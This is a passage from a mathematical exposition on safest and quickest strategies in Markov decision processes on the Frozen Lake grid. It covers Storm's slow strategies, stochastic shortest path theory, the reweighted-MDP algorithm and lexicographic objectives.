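But the rule allows any move that has a chance above zero of leading into the set. In the start cell, it allows left, down and right, although two of these take 93 steps and the third takes 49. In a larger area of open ice, it may allow a move that usually takes the agent the wrong way and only occasionally makes it slip in the right direction.

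Another method, called FRET ("find, revise, eliminate traps"), starts from estimates that are too high and removes the traps one after another. Steinmetz and colleagues explain that this is necessary because maximising the chance of success amounts to collecting a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, so going round in a loop carries no penalty. If every step carried a penalty, an endless loop would add up to an infinite one, and the program would avoid it by itself. After each search, FRET looks for loops away from the goal and forces the next search to leave them.

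The original version checks all the tied moves at once, which at first can mean nearly the whole model. Steinmetz and colleagues check only the moves that the current strategy makes, and report a 32% gain in solved problems from this change. Both versions guarantee that the agent eventually leaves the loop, though it may take a long time.

The user does not ask for speed either. The PRISM manual shows how to request a strategy with the highest probability of reaching a state labelled "goal". This request sets no condition on the number of steps, so a solver can correctly return a strategy that takes thousands of them.

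### One hundred random lakes

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used their 100 random lakes to measure how slow such strategies can be. Each lake is a 10-by-10 grid with walls along the border, which leaves an 8-by-8 area inside. Each inner cell became a wall with probability 0.1, and each remaining cell became a hole with the same probability. They picked the start and the goal at random from the empty cells. The ice was as slippery as on their example lake.

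For every lake, they again set Storm to maximise only the chance of success, and compared its strategy with the quickest of the safest strategies, which their own algorithm finds.

Storm's strategy took at least twice as long on 9 lakes out of 10. On 69% of the lakes it took at least 10 times as long, and on 23% at least 1,000 times. The published table has one lake from each tenth of the ranking, from the smallest difference to the largest:

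| Best chance | Quickest safest strategy (steps) | Storm's strategy (steps) | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 76.48 | 76.48 | 1 |
| 0.52 | 299.75 | 629.16 | 2.1 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 12.12 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 3.44 | 34.47 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 7.71 | 137.56 | 18 |
| 0.68 | 264.04 | 9,598.81 | 36 |
| 1.00 | 112.69 | 9,367.02 | 83 |
| 0.91 | 11.49 | 5,879.63 | 512 |
| 1.00 | 3.66 | 5,711.76 | 1,561 |
| 0.91 | 12.89 | 149,357.57 | 11,587 |

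The lakes are in order, so the median lies between the fifth and sixth rows, and Storm's strategy took between 18 and 36 times as long as necessary on a typical lake. The lake with 345.34 steps against 33.85, a factor of about 10, is fairly mild by comparison. Storm's strategy there makes the robot loop around a 6-by-3-cell area on the left of the grid until it happens to slip out.

Storm did not do worst on the lakes where every safest strategy is slow. On the lake in the second row, any safest strategy needs at least about 300 steps on average, and Storm's took only twice that. On the lake in the ninth row, the robot can reach the goal with certainty and take under 4 steps on average, but Storm's strategy took more than 5,700. A likely reason is that fewer moves are tied near holes. Next to a hole, there may be only one move that keeps the best chance of reaching the goal, as in most cells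 of the 4x4 lake, so the solver cannot choose badly. On open ice, all four moves may keep that chance, so the solver can choose one that makes no progress.

These figures come from one solver, one grid size and one degree of slipperiness, and the table shows only ten of the hundred lakes. Another solver could break ties differently and return faster or slower strategies on the same lakes, so the percentages do not apply to solvers in general. The experiment shows that the problem occurs in practice, with a widely used program and on small grids not designed to cause it.

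### Where 149,358 steps come from

On open ice the robot slips to a particular side with probability 1/12. If it needs five such slips in a row to leave an area, each try succeeds with probability

$$\left(\frac1{12}\right)^5=\frac{1}{248{,}832}.$$

If every miss sent the robot back to the beginning, it would need 271,452 steps on average, which is the same order of magnitude as the longest average in the table. A miss usually sets the robot back only one cell, but that is enough to produce averages of this size.

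A corridor one cell wide, without holes, turns at a right angle in every cell, like a staircase. Because of these turns, a robot that tries to move back can slip forward instead. It moves back with probability 10/11 and forward with probability 1/11. In the first cell there is no way back, so the robot pushes against a wall until it slips forward.

Let $d_k$ be the average number of steps the robot needs to get from the $k$-th cell to the next when it always presses back. The first cell takes $d_1=11$ steps. In later cells, a robot that moves back has to return before it can try again, so

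$$d_k=1+\tfrac{10}{11}\,(d_{k-1}+d_k),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d_k=11+10\,d_{k-1}.$$

Each cell takes this robot about ten times as long as the one before. The table compares it with a robot that always presses forward and moves forward with probability 10/11 from the second cell on.

| Cells advanced | Pressing forward (steps) | Pressing back (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 132 |
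| 3 | 3.4 | 1,353 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 13,574 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 135,795 |

Both robots are certain to get through the corridor, and all their moves are value-preserving, so none of them lowers the best chance of reaching the goal. A rule that allows any move with some chance of leading closer to the goal allows both pressing forward and pressing back, since either can bring a robot closer.

Doubling the distance in the random walk along a wall only quadruples the time, but each extra cell in the corridor multiplies the time by ten, because the robot's own moves push it away from the exit.

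## When minimising expected steps also gives the best chance

The two robots in the corridor are both certain to get through, but one takes about 6 steps on average and the other 135,795. A program that minimises expected steps picks the faster one, even though it doesn't calculate the chance of success. This works only when some strategy reaches the goal with probability 1 from the start and every step adds to the total. Any strategy with the fewest expected steps is then also a safest strategy.

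The result is part of the theory of the stochastic shortest path problem, which Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991) put into its standard form in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*.

### The proof

If a strategy has any chance of missing the goal, its hitting time $T$ averaged over all runs is infinite, because $T=\infty$ in the runs that fail. A strategy with a finite average therefore reaches the goal with probability 1.

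This is only half of the proof. If the strategies that are certain to succeed also took infinitely many steps on average, all strategies would tie and a program could return any of them. Some strategies that are certain to succeed are that slow. On the 8x8 lake, an agent could press up in the start corner and count the presses, $k$, it needs to get out. It could then drift along the top row for another $2^k$ steps before heading for the goal. It arrives with probability 1, but its average time is infinite, because needing one more press is 2/3 as likely but doubles the wait.

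An agent needs memory to waste time like this. If any strategy is certain to reach the goal from the start, then so is some memoryless, deterministic strategy, and its expected number of steps is finite. Let $n$ be the number of cells the agent may visit under that strategy, including the goal, and let $p$ be the smallest probability of any possible result of its moves. The agent must be certain to reach the goal from each of these cells, or the strategy would sometimes fail from the start. So a chain of possible moves leads from each cell to the goal. The shortest such chain visits no cell twice, so it has at most $n-1$ steps, as Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note.

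The agent follows that chain exactly with probability at least $p^{n-1}$, which is at least $p^n$. In every block of $n$ steps, wherever the block begins, it therefore has a chance of at least $p^n$ of arriving. It needs at most $1/p^n$ blocks on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\;\le\;\frac{n}{p^{\,n}}.$$

The minimum expected number of steps is therefore finite, and any strategy that attains it reaches the goal with probability 1. So does any other strategy with a finite expected number of steps, so a program can stop before finding the exact minimum and still return a safest strategy. The proof also holds when steps have different weights, provided each weight is at least some fixed positive amount, because a run that never reaches the goal still has an infinite total weight.

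We can replace $n$ in the bound with $D$, the number of moves in the shortest chain from the farthest of these cells. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) states a bound of this form, $D/p^D$. This bound can be far too high. For the walk around the edge of the 8x8 lake, $D=14$ and $p=1/3$, which gives about 67 million steps, while the true average is 168. But some strategies that are certain to succeed do take a time that grows exponentially with the distance. For the robot that presses back in the corridor, $D=5$ and $p=1/11$, and the bound of 805,255 steps is only about six times the true average.

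### The stochastic shortest path problem

An ordinary shortest path problem is to find the shortest route through a network of roads. In the stochastic version, the traveller chooses an action at each junction, but the road that follows is random. The aim is to reach the destination at the lowest expected cost. Eaton and Zadeh first formulated it in 1962 as a "problem of pursuit", in which a pursuer tries to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. They treated the positions of pursuer and target together as a single state, so interception became a fixed destination. Other authors called it the first passage problem and transient programming. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis introduced a fourth name, the stochastic shortest path problem.

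They call a memoryless strategy *proper* if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. Their main assumption has two parts:

- at least one proper strategy exists;
- every improper strategy has an infinite expected cost from at least one state.

In an ordinary road network, these conditions mean that every junction has a route to the destination and every loop has a positive length. Single steps may have negative costs, which earlier versions of the theory did not allow.

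Under this assumption, and with finitely many actions, they prove that some proper strategy has the lowest expected cost from every state. If each step costs 1, the lowest expected costs $J(s)$ solve

$$J(s)=1+\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,J(s'),\qquad J(\text{goal})=0.$$

The equation for expected steps looks like the one for the best chance, but it has only one solution. The best-chance equation allows false solutions because an agent can go round a loop without any change in its value. In the expected-steps equation each step adds 1, so no finite numbers can satisfy it around a loop that avoids the goal when the loop's own moves are the best ones. In the loop's cell with the smallest number, the average after the move would be at least that number, and adding 1 would make it larger, but the equation requires the two to be equal.

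The extra 1 also makes ties harmless. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that a memoryless strategy is optimal if and only if it picks a minimising action in every state, so a program can break ties in any order. On the top row of the 4x4 lake, a strategy could preserve the best chance at every step and still never reach the goal, but this cannot happen with a strategy that minimises expected steps at every state when the assumption holds.

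Expected steps can also serve as evidence that a given strategy arrives. For the walk around the edge of the 8x8 lake, the average number of steps left from each cell is:

```
168 165 159 150 138 123 105  84
                             81
                             75
                             66
                             54
                             39
                             21
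                              0
```

From the cell marked 165, pressing up leads to 168, 165 or 159 with equal probability. Their average is 164, which is one less than 165, and the number also falls by 1 on average from every other cell before the goal. Because the numbers cannot fall below zero, the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Akshay and colleagues call such numbers a ranking supermartingale, and require only that they fall by some fixed amount on average. They prove that a finite model has one exactly when the strategy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

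### Which lakes meet the condition

No strategy reaches the goal from inside a hole, so neither standard lake has a proper strategy in the strict sense. For problems with a known start, Kolobov and colleagues require only that some strategy is certain to reach the goal from that start, and that every strategy that might not reach it has an infinite expected cost. Value iteration over the whole grid still does not converge, because the values of the holes grow without limit.

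A program can avoid this by first deleting the cells from which success is not certain. It starts with the dead ends. Next it deletes every move that might lead to a deleted cell, and then every cell from which the remaining moves no longer lead to the goal. It repeats these two deletions until nothing changes. The start cell remains exactly when its best chance of reaching the goal is 1.

On the 8x8 lake the program keeps the start cell, because the agent can stay on the top row and the right-hand column, neither of which has any holes. On the 4x4 lake the program first deletes the holes, then cell 6, where every move might end in a hole. Cell 10 then has no permitted move, and once it is deleted, neither does cell 9. Cells 8 and 13 are deleted next, then 4 and 14. The four cells of the top row still have a safe move, up, but the agent can no longer reach the goal from them, so the program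 deletes them too and only the goal remains.

The test depends on which slips are possible, not on how likely they are. If the agent moves as intended with probability 0.99, it can walk the shortest path across the 4x4 lake without slipping in 94% of games. The lake still fails the test, and every strategy has an infinite expected number of steps. Minimising expected steps therefore ranks a strategy that wins at least 94% of games equally with one that never leaves the top row. If slips are impossible, the minimum expected number of steps drops from infinity to 6.

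In these cases Kolobov and colleagues first maximise the chance of success, then compare costs only over successful runs. Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, proposes the same order of priorities and notes that it gives the same strategies as ordinary cost minimisation when the shortest path assumptions hold.

Five of the ten random lakes in the table of Storm's results have a best chance of 1.00 of reaching the goal. If those figures are not rounded, the user could have found a quickest safest strategy for those lakes directly by using Storm to minimise expected steps.

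### Steps that cost nothing

The condition also requires every step to carry a penalty. Suppose a designer gives a robot on the 8x8 lake a penalty of 1 for every step except those on the top row, perhaps because it can recharge there. Any crossing adds up to a penalty of at least 7, since the robot must reach the bottom row, while pressing up on the top row forever adds none. The strategy with the lowest total penalty therefore never reaches the goal, even though another strategy is certain to reach it.

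A free loop can give the equations more than one solution, even when looping is not optimal. In an example by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, a traveller at one junction can either go to the destination and earn 1, or move for free to a second junction, where the only road leads back and is also free. The best total cost from either junction is −1. But the equations also hold if both junctions have the value −2 or any lower number, because the free moves let each junction's value equal the other's. If the road to the destination earns nothing, reaching it and circling forever both cost 0, so both are optimal.

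Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, examine loops whose total cost is zero or negative. They find that an improper strategy may be optimal and that the usual algorithms may not converge to the right costs. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, give weaker conditions under which the problem is still well defined: the target must be reachable from every state, and no loop may have a negative cost. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, avoid these difficulties by assigning a positive length to every action and an infinite length to every run that misses the target.

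A designer can also leave failure unpenalised by accident, by counting steps only until the game ends, because a game of Frozen Lake ends in a hole as well as at the goal. The theorem applies only if the count continues forever after a fall. On the three-cell lake, pressing right ends the game after 3 steps on average and pressing up ends it after 1.5, so minimising the expected number of steps until the game ends means pressing up, which leads to a fall half the time. On the 8x8 lake, the nearest hole is 5 moves from the start and the goal is 14 moves away.

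Teichteil-Königsbuch gives a more extreme case, in which staying in a dead end is free and one action earns a reward. A cautious strategy reaches the goal with probability 0.95 at an expected cost of 1.1. Another strategy collects the reward and reaches the goal with probability 0.05 at an expected cost of −0.9. Minimising expected cost therefore means choosing the second. If each step in the dead end cost 1, both strategies would have infinite expected cost, and the criterion could not be used to choose between them.

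### The same risk at every step

Speed and safety also seem to go together when every step carries the same risk of death, as might be the case for a machine that can break down at any moment, because fewer steps mean fewer chances to die. No strategy is certain to succeed in such a world, so the probability-1 condition fails. But we can still find the strategy that would take the fewest steps on average if nothing could kill the agent, and ask whether it also has the best chance of survival.

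Let $r$ be the risk per step and $T$ the number of steps the journey would take without deaths. A journey of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $(1-r)^t$, so the chance of success is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r)^{T}\big].$$

This is also the value of a reward of 1 at the goal with a discount factor of $1-r$. *Controlling the low-temperature Ising model using spatiotemporal Markov decision theory* (2025) likewise expresses discounted rewards in terms of hitting times. The value depends on the whole distribution of $T$, not just its average.

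Suppose the risk is 10% per step and the agent has two routes. One always takes 10 steps. The other is a gamble that leads straight to the goal in one step half the time, and otherwise leaves the agent with 20 more steps to walk. The gamble takes 1 or 21 steps with equal odds, so its average is 11. The steady route has the lower average, but it succeeds with probability $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$, while the gamble succeeds with probability

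$$\tfrac12\left(0.9+0.9^{21}\right)\approx 0.50.$$

When the gamble succeeds, it saves 9 steps and raises the chance of survival from 0.35 to 0.90. When it fails, it adds 11 steps but lowers the chance only from 0.35 to 0.11. An agent on a long journey will probably die anyway, so extra steps at the end lower its chance of survival only a little.

With a lower risk the order reverses:

| Risk per step | Always 10 steps | 1 or 21 steps |
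|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| 1% | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| 2% | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.505 |

If the risk per step, $r$, is small enough, each step lowers the chance of survival by almost exactly $r$, and the chance of success is close to $1-r\,\mathbb{E}[T]$. The route with fewer expected steps is then safer. In this example, $r$ has to be just under 2% or lower for this to hold. The quicker strategy is also the safer one at every level of risk if, for every number of steps, it is at least as likely as the other to have reached the goal by then.

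On Frozen Lake the risk varies greatly from cell to cell. Under the safest strategy for the 4x4 lake, it is zero everywhere except in cell 6. Extra steps elsewhere do not reduce the agent's chance of reaching the goal, so a long detour can be safer than a short route past the holes.

### Quicker routes that sometimes fail

Even where the probability-1 condition holds, a risky shortcut may be much quicker when it succeeds. On the 8x8 lake with a success rate of 0.99, an agent that follows a shortest path crosses in 14 steps without slipping in 87% of games. Any strategy that is certain to succeed takes at least 3,000 steps on average.

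Minimising expected steps nevertheless rules out the shortcut. The last move on any 14-step path to the goal has a 1-in-200 chance of ending in the hole at cell 54, and a failed run counts as infinitely long, so the average is infinite. The theorem holds because failure is counted this way. Speed and safety still conflict for someone who would accept a few lost games to save thousands of steps, because that person does not treat a lost game as infinitely long.

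A route with the best chance of eventually reaching the goal also may not have the best chance of reaching it on time. Randour and colleagues describe a commuter who can cycle, drive or take the train, and will eventually get to work by any of them. Driving has the lowest average time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 in heavy traffic. The train takes 37 minutes when it is on time, which is nine times in ten, and a late train usually comes within 3 minutes. A commuter who waits for late trains gets to work within 40 minutes on 99% of days.

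## Finding the quickest of the safest strategies

Minimising the expected number of steps finds a safest strategy only if some strategy is certain to reach the goal. No strategy is certain to reach it on the 4x4 lake, so the expected number of steps is infinite for every strategy and a program cannot use it to choose between them. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues solve this problem by building a second MDP from the first, in which the agent never falls into a hole and some strategies are certain to reach the goal. The quickest of these strategies is also the quickest of the safest strategies on the original lake.

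### The algorithm

1. Compute the best chance $V(s)$ for every state.
2. Delete every state with $V(s)=0$.
3. In the remaining states, delete every action that is not value-preserving.
4. Multiply each remaining probability by the best chance after the move, divided by the best chance before it:

$$P'(s,a,s')=P(s,a,s')\,\frac{V(s')}{V(s)}.$$

5. Find a strategy that minimises the expected number of steps to the goal in this *reweighted MDP*.

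The new probabilities for each action add up to 1, because the action is value-preserving:

$$\sum_{s'}P'(s,a,s')=\frac{1}{V(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')=\frac{V(s)}{V(s)}=1.$$

For any other action, the sum would be less than 1. Slips into a hole get probability 0, and slips towards cells with a higher best chance of reaching the goal become more likely.

Deleting actions alone would still let the agent press up forever on the top row of the 4x4 lake. Step 5 rules this out because each press adds 1 to the total.

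### Why it works

Take any strategy $\sigma$ that uses only value-preserving actions, and any path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_n$ that first reaches the goal at $s_n$. Reweighting multiplies the probability of this path by

$$\frac{V(s_1)}{V(s_0)}\cdot\frac{V(s_2)}{V(s_1)}\cdots\frac{V(s_n)}{V(s_{n-1})}=\frac{V(s_n)}{V(s_0)}=\frac{1}{V(s_0)}.$$

On a successful path, the best chances of reaching the goal from the intermediate states cancel, and the best chance from the goal itself is 1. Reweighting therefore divides the probability of every successful path by the same number, $V(s_0)$.

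Adding up all the successful paths gives

$$\mathbb{P}'_\sigma(T<\infty)=\frac{\mathbb{P}_\sigma(T<\infty)}{V(s_0)}.$$

The right-hand side is 1 exactly when $\sigma$ has the best chance of reaching the goal. Safest strategies use only value-preserving actions, so step 3 removes none of them. Therefore, the safest strategies on the real lake are exactly those that reach the goal with probability 1 in the reweighted MDP.

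For a safest strategy, $V(s_0)$ is also its own chance of success, so

$$\mathbb{E}'_\sigma[T]=\sum_k k\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_\sigma(T=k)}{V(s_0)}=\mathbb{E}_\sigma[\,T\mid T<\infty\,].$$

Its expected number of steps in the reweighted MDP equals its conditional expected steps on the real lake.

We still have to show that step 5 returns a safest strategy. Some memoryless strategy is safest from every state, and in the reweighted MDP it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. Every step adds 1 to the total being minimized, so by the theory of the stochastic shortest path problem, the minimum is finite and any strategy that attains it also reaches the goal with probability 1 in the reweighted MDP. Such a strategy is therefore safest, and no other safest strategy has a smaller conditional expected number of steps.

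The published proof contains a small error. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues write that every safest strategy takes a finite number of steps on average in the reweighted MDP, but an agent with memory can be certain to arrive and still take infinitely many steps on average. The theorem still holds because the proof needs only one safest strategy with a finite average, and the memoryless strategy is one.

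### The odds in games that succeed

Kolobov and colleagues explain the ratio in step 4 as a conditional probability. Suppose the agent takes a value-preserving action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as safely as possible from then on. $P'(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action led to $s'$, given that the agent eventually reaches the goal. Lucky slips are more common in successful games than in games overall, and the ratio measures how much more common they are.

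Probability theorists call this Doob's *h*-transform. Lo, Menshikov and Wade (2022), in *Strong transience for one-dimensional Markov chains with asymptotically zero drifts*, use it to study random processes that may wander off and never return. They let $h(i)$ be the probability of ever reaching state 0 from state $i$, and multiply each transition probability from $i$ to $j$ by $h(j)/h(i)$. They prove that, until it reaches 0, the new process behaves exactly as the old one does in the runs that get there. Their result covers the mean of every positive power of the arrival time. For a safest strategy on the lake, the reweighted MDP therefore also gives the spread of the crossing times in successful games.

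Doob's transform applies to a process without choices, and $h$ is that process's own chance of arriving. The algorithm uses the best chance $V$ for every strategy at once. For a safest strategy the two agree in every state the agent can get to, but for other strategies they may differ. For example, an agent that always presses up in the start cell of the 4x4 lake wins from cell 9 with probability 1/2, although the best chance there is 14/17. In the reweighted MDP it wins from cell 9 with probability

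$$\frac{1/2}{14/17}=\frac{17}{28}\approx 0.61.$$

This is below 1, so its expected number of steps is infinite and step 5 rejects it.

On the 4x4 lake, the best strategy takes 49.0 steps on average, but a simpler method that doesn't use $V$ gives 58.7. It deletes the holes and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, which changes only the odds in cell 6, to 1/2 for each of the two safe slips. This in effect lets the agent try again whenever it falls. Games with many visits to cell 6 rarely succeed on the real lake, but this method counts them as if they succeeded as often as any other.

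### The 4x4 lake step by step

The reweighted 4x4 lake has 12 cells, since the four holes are gone, and the only choice that still matters is the move in the start cell. In the top row and in cells 4 and 8, every possible next cell has the same best chance, 14/17, so the odds do not change. They change in the other five cells:

| Cell and move | Odds in the reweighted MDP |
|---|---|
| 9, down | 14/42 to cell 8, 15/42 to cell 13, 13/42 to cell 10 |
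| 10, left | 14/39 to cell 9, 9/39 to cell 6, 16/39 to cell 14 |
| 6, left or right | 14/27 to cell 2, 13/27 to cell 10 |
| 13, right | 14/45 to cell 9, 15/45 to stay, 16/45 to cell 14 |
| 14, down | 15/48 to cell 13, 16/48 to stay, 17/48 to the goal |

On the real lake, each of these outcomes has probability 1/3, and the missing third outcome in cell 6 is a fall.

Let $m_s$ be the expected number of steps from cell $s$ to the goal. The five cells give five equations:

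$$\begin{aligned}
m_9&=1+\tfrac{1}{42}(14m_8+15m_{13}+13m_{10})\\
m_{10}&=1+\tfrac{1}{39}(14m_9+9m_6+16m_{14})\\
m_6&=1+\tfrac{1}{27}(14m_2+13m_{10})\\
m_{13}&=1+\tfrac{1}{45}(14m_9+15m_{13}+16m_{14})\\
m_{14}&=1+\tfrac{1}{48}(15m_{13}+16m_{14})
\end{aligned}$$

The choice of move in the start cell affects these equations only through the average time $c$ that the agent takes to get from there to cell 4. The walk from cell 4 to cell 8 takes $c+3$ steps, because the agent may slide back to the start, and the walk from cell 8 to cell 9 takes $c+6$. An agent in cell 2 needs 15 steps to drift back to the start. This gives

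$$m_8=m_9+c+6,\qquad m_0=m_9+3c+9,\qquad m_2=m_9+3c+24.$$

The equations for cells 13 and 14 together give $m_{13}=(138+28m_9)/45$ and $m_{14}=(141+14m_9)/48$. It follows from the equation for cell 9 that $m_{10}=(56m_9-516-42c)/39$, and from the one for cell 6 that $m_6=(98m_9+573+84c)/81$. Putting these into the equation for cell 10 leaves

$$238\,m_9=5991+462c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_0=\frac{8133+1176c}{238}.$$

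In a successful game, the agent makes the trip from the start to cell 4 an average of 1176/238, or about 4.9, times, so each extra step on that trip adds about 4.9 steps to the whole crossing.

If the agent always presses left in the start cell, it slides down with probability 1/3 at each step, so $c=3$. If it presses down or right, it may also slide to cell 1, and then it needs 9 steps on average to return:

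$$c=1+\tfrac13\,c+\tfrac13\,(9+c),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=12.$$

The resulting averages are

$$\text{left: }\frac{11661}{238}\approx 49.0,\qquad \text{down or right: }\frac{22245}{238}\approx 93.5.$$

If it always presses up, it never gets to cell 4. If it presses left with probability $\varepsilon$ and up otherwise, $c=12/\varepsilon-9$, and the crossing takes about

$$\frac{59.3}{\varepsilon}-10.3$$

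steps. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 5,919, about 120 times as long as necessary.

With left in the start cell, the expected steps from each cell, rounded to whole numbers, are:

```
49   58   64   67
46   hole 48   hole
40   31   28   hole
hole 22   12   goal
```

These numbers confirm that left is the best move in the start cell. If the agent presses up once and left on every later visit, the whole crossing takes

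$$1+\tfrac13(49+49+58)=53$$

steps. Pressing down or right once gives 52. A single wrong press therefore costs only 3 or 4 steps. The large delays come from a strategy that makes the same choice every time the agent is back in the start cell.

### The same method in 2012

In 2012, Kolobov and colleagues published the same reweighted MDP that Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used in 2023. They called the two-stage calculation *infinite-penalty value iteration*, since it treats a dead end as infinitely bad. Teichteil-Königsbuch published the same equations that year and named the method GPCI, for "goal-probability and -cost iteration". Busatto-Gaston and colleagues cite neither paper, and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier work on computing strategies for several objectives had formally covered this pair of aims. Kolobov and colleagues gave only proof sketches, and Teichteil-Königsbuch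 left out the proof of the main theorem because of its length. The 2023 paper spells out the argument for all strategies, including those that use randomness or memory.

Both papers from 2012 allow each move to have its own cost, such as the energy it uses. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that their method extends to positive costs too. The proof barely changes, since dividing the probability of every successful path by the same number works for costs as well as for steps. Teichteil-Königsbuch gives an example with two actions that both lead to success with probability 0.95. With the cheaper one, a successful run costs 1 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.05, so the conditional average is

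$$\frac{0.9\times1+0.05\times2}{0.95}\approx 1.05.$$

With the other action, every run costs 1 more, so its average is 2.05 (the paper prints 1.85 by mistake).

The costs need to be strictly positive, because zero-cost loops cause the same trouble in the reweighted MDP as in any other stochastic shortest path problem.

### Whether failed runs should count

Conditional expected steps ignore the time an agent spends on runs that fail. Someone who pays for every step may prefer to count those too, and this can reverse the choice between two safest strategies. Suppose an agent can choose between two routes:

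- Route A reaches the goal in one step half the time. Otherwise it leads into a detour of 100 more steps, which ends at the goal one time in 100 and in a dead end the rest of the time.
- Route B always takes 3 steps and then ends at the goal with probability 0.505 or in a dead end.

| | Chance of success | Steps in successful runs | Steps in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.505 | 1.99 | 51 |
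| Route B | 0.505 | 3 | 3 |

The algorithm picks route A because nearly all its successes take one step. It does not account for the other half of the runs, in which the agent walks 101 steps and almost always fails.

Teichteil-Königsbuch ran an experiment in which averaging cost over all runs, rather than only successful ones, looks bad. In a grid world with doors, the goal may vanish each time the agent passes through one. The two ways through the doors have the same chance of success, but one has a lower cost in successful runs and the other in failed runs. Two standard planners that averaged over all runs found the best chance of success but chose the way with the lower cost in failed runs, so their successful runs had a far higher cost than necessary. Which average to use depends on whether failed runs have any cost to the user.

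Kolobov and colleagues also study a one-stage method, in which the agent incurs a fixed penalty $D$ for ending in a dead end and a program minimises the total expected cost. They state a theorem that, for any large enough penalty, this method gives the same strategies as the two-stage method. The two routes are a counterexample. With a large penalty, route A has an expected cost of $51+0.495D$ and route B has an expected cost of $3+0.495D$, so the one-stage method picks route B. This holds for every penalty above 400, even if the agent may give up at the start of the detour and take the penalty at once. The idea behind their proof does show that a large penalty forces the agent to use a safest strategy. But the one-stage method then breaks ties by the average cost over all runs, whereas the two-stage method uses the average over successful runs only.

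The difference did not show up in their experiments. On 21 benchmark problems from planning competitions, a penalty of 500 gave strategies that were optimal by both standards, and the one-stage method was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. The two-stage method was slower because it had to check all the tied moves for loops when computing the best chance of reaching the goal.

### Exact ties and rounded numbers

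Every step of the algorithm takes polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A user can run it with two calls to a tool like Storm, one to compute the best chances and one to minimise expected steps. But the algorithm requires every transition probability, and step 3 tests whether two numbers are exactly equal.

Value iteration only approximates the best chances of reaching the goal, so a program that compares them strictly may treat two tied moves as different and delete the quicker one. After $k$ rounds, each value is the best chance of reaching the goal within $k$ steps. Of two tied moves, the one with the higher value therefore leads to fewer very long runs, but it may not have the lower average time.

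A program can instead keep every move whose chance of success is within a small tolerance $\delta$ of the best. Each move then lowers that chance by at most $\delta$, so the total loss over a game that lasts $N$ steps on average is at most $\delta N$. With a tolerance of one in a million and an average of 5,000 steps, the loss is at most half a percentage point.

Allowing a loss of safety too small to notice can change the strategy completely. If the success rate on the 8x8 lake is 0.999999, waiting for slips in the right-hand column takes at least 30 million steps on average. An agent that walks straight down that column crosses the lake in about 14 steps and falls into a hole about once in a million games. A program with a tolerance of one in a million treats the moves of this walk as tied with the safe ones, and returns the walk because it is quicker. Many users would prefer this answer,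 even though it is not a safest strategy.

Exact fractions avoid the problem, as in the hand calculation for the 4x4 lake, but they can become very long on large models. They do not help when the transition probabilities are estimated from data. In cell 6, for example, left and right are tied only because all slips are equally likely, and almost any estimation error breaks the tie.

### Other second objectives

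Busatto-Gaston and colleagues conjecture that the method works for any second objective that assigns a number $g$ to each run. That is, the average of $g$ over the successful runs of a safest strategy should equal its average over all the strategy's runs in the reweighted MDP. For reaching a goal, the argument with the cancelling ratios already proves this wherever the averages exist. The game ends at the goal, so the path there determines the whole run, and reweighting divides the probability of every such path by $V(s_0)$.

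Finding the best strategy for $g$ is the harder part. When the objective is the average number of steps, any strategy with a finite average is certain to arrive. With another objective, a strategy that never arrives may have the best score in the reweighted MDP, so the program must also require arrival with probability 1.

Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*. "Lexicographic" means that the objectives have a strict order of priority, so a lower one only breaks ties in those above it. Some of their objectives add up costs along the way, while others count only the worst single step, such as the narrowest gap a robot passes through. To handle the worst step, they include the highest cost so far in the state. After a high-cost step, steps with lower costs don't change this maximum,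 so the agent can go round in circles without making its score worse. They prevent this by limiting the number of steps. Their method considers only strategies that complete the task with probability 1, which rules out the 4x4 lake as it stands. In principle, one could apply it to the reweighted lake, where such strategies exist.

Loops also cause difficulties when the second objective is to avoid something. Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, study games with an opponent and several ordered objectives, each of which is either to reach certain states or to avoid them. They handle the objectives one at a time and delete the actions that are not optimal for each. In one example, the player's first priority is to reach a set of target states and the second is to avoid a set of bad states. The best strategy reaches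 a target with probability 1/2 and avoids the bad states with probability 1/4. But the player can also move back and forth between two states without lowering either value at any step. A player who does this forever is certain to avoid the bad states but never reaches a target. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also require the player to actually pursue the higher-priority reaching objectives. The resulting optimal strategies need no coin tosses, and the player only has to remember which objectives it has already met or failed.

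Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also describe a version with three objectives, in order of priority: avoid the holes, reach the goal, and do it quickly. The program deletes actions once for each of the first two objectives, then minimises expected steps. The order matters, because putting hole avoidance first on the 4x4 lake keeps the agent on the top row forever.

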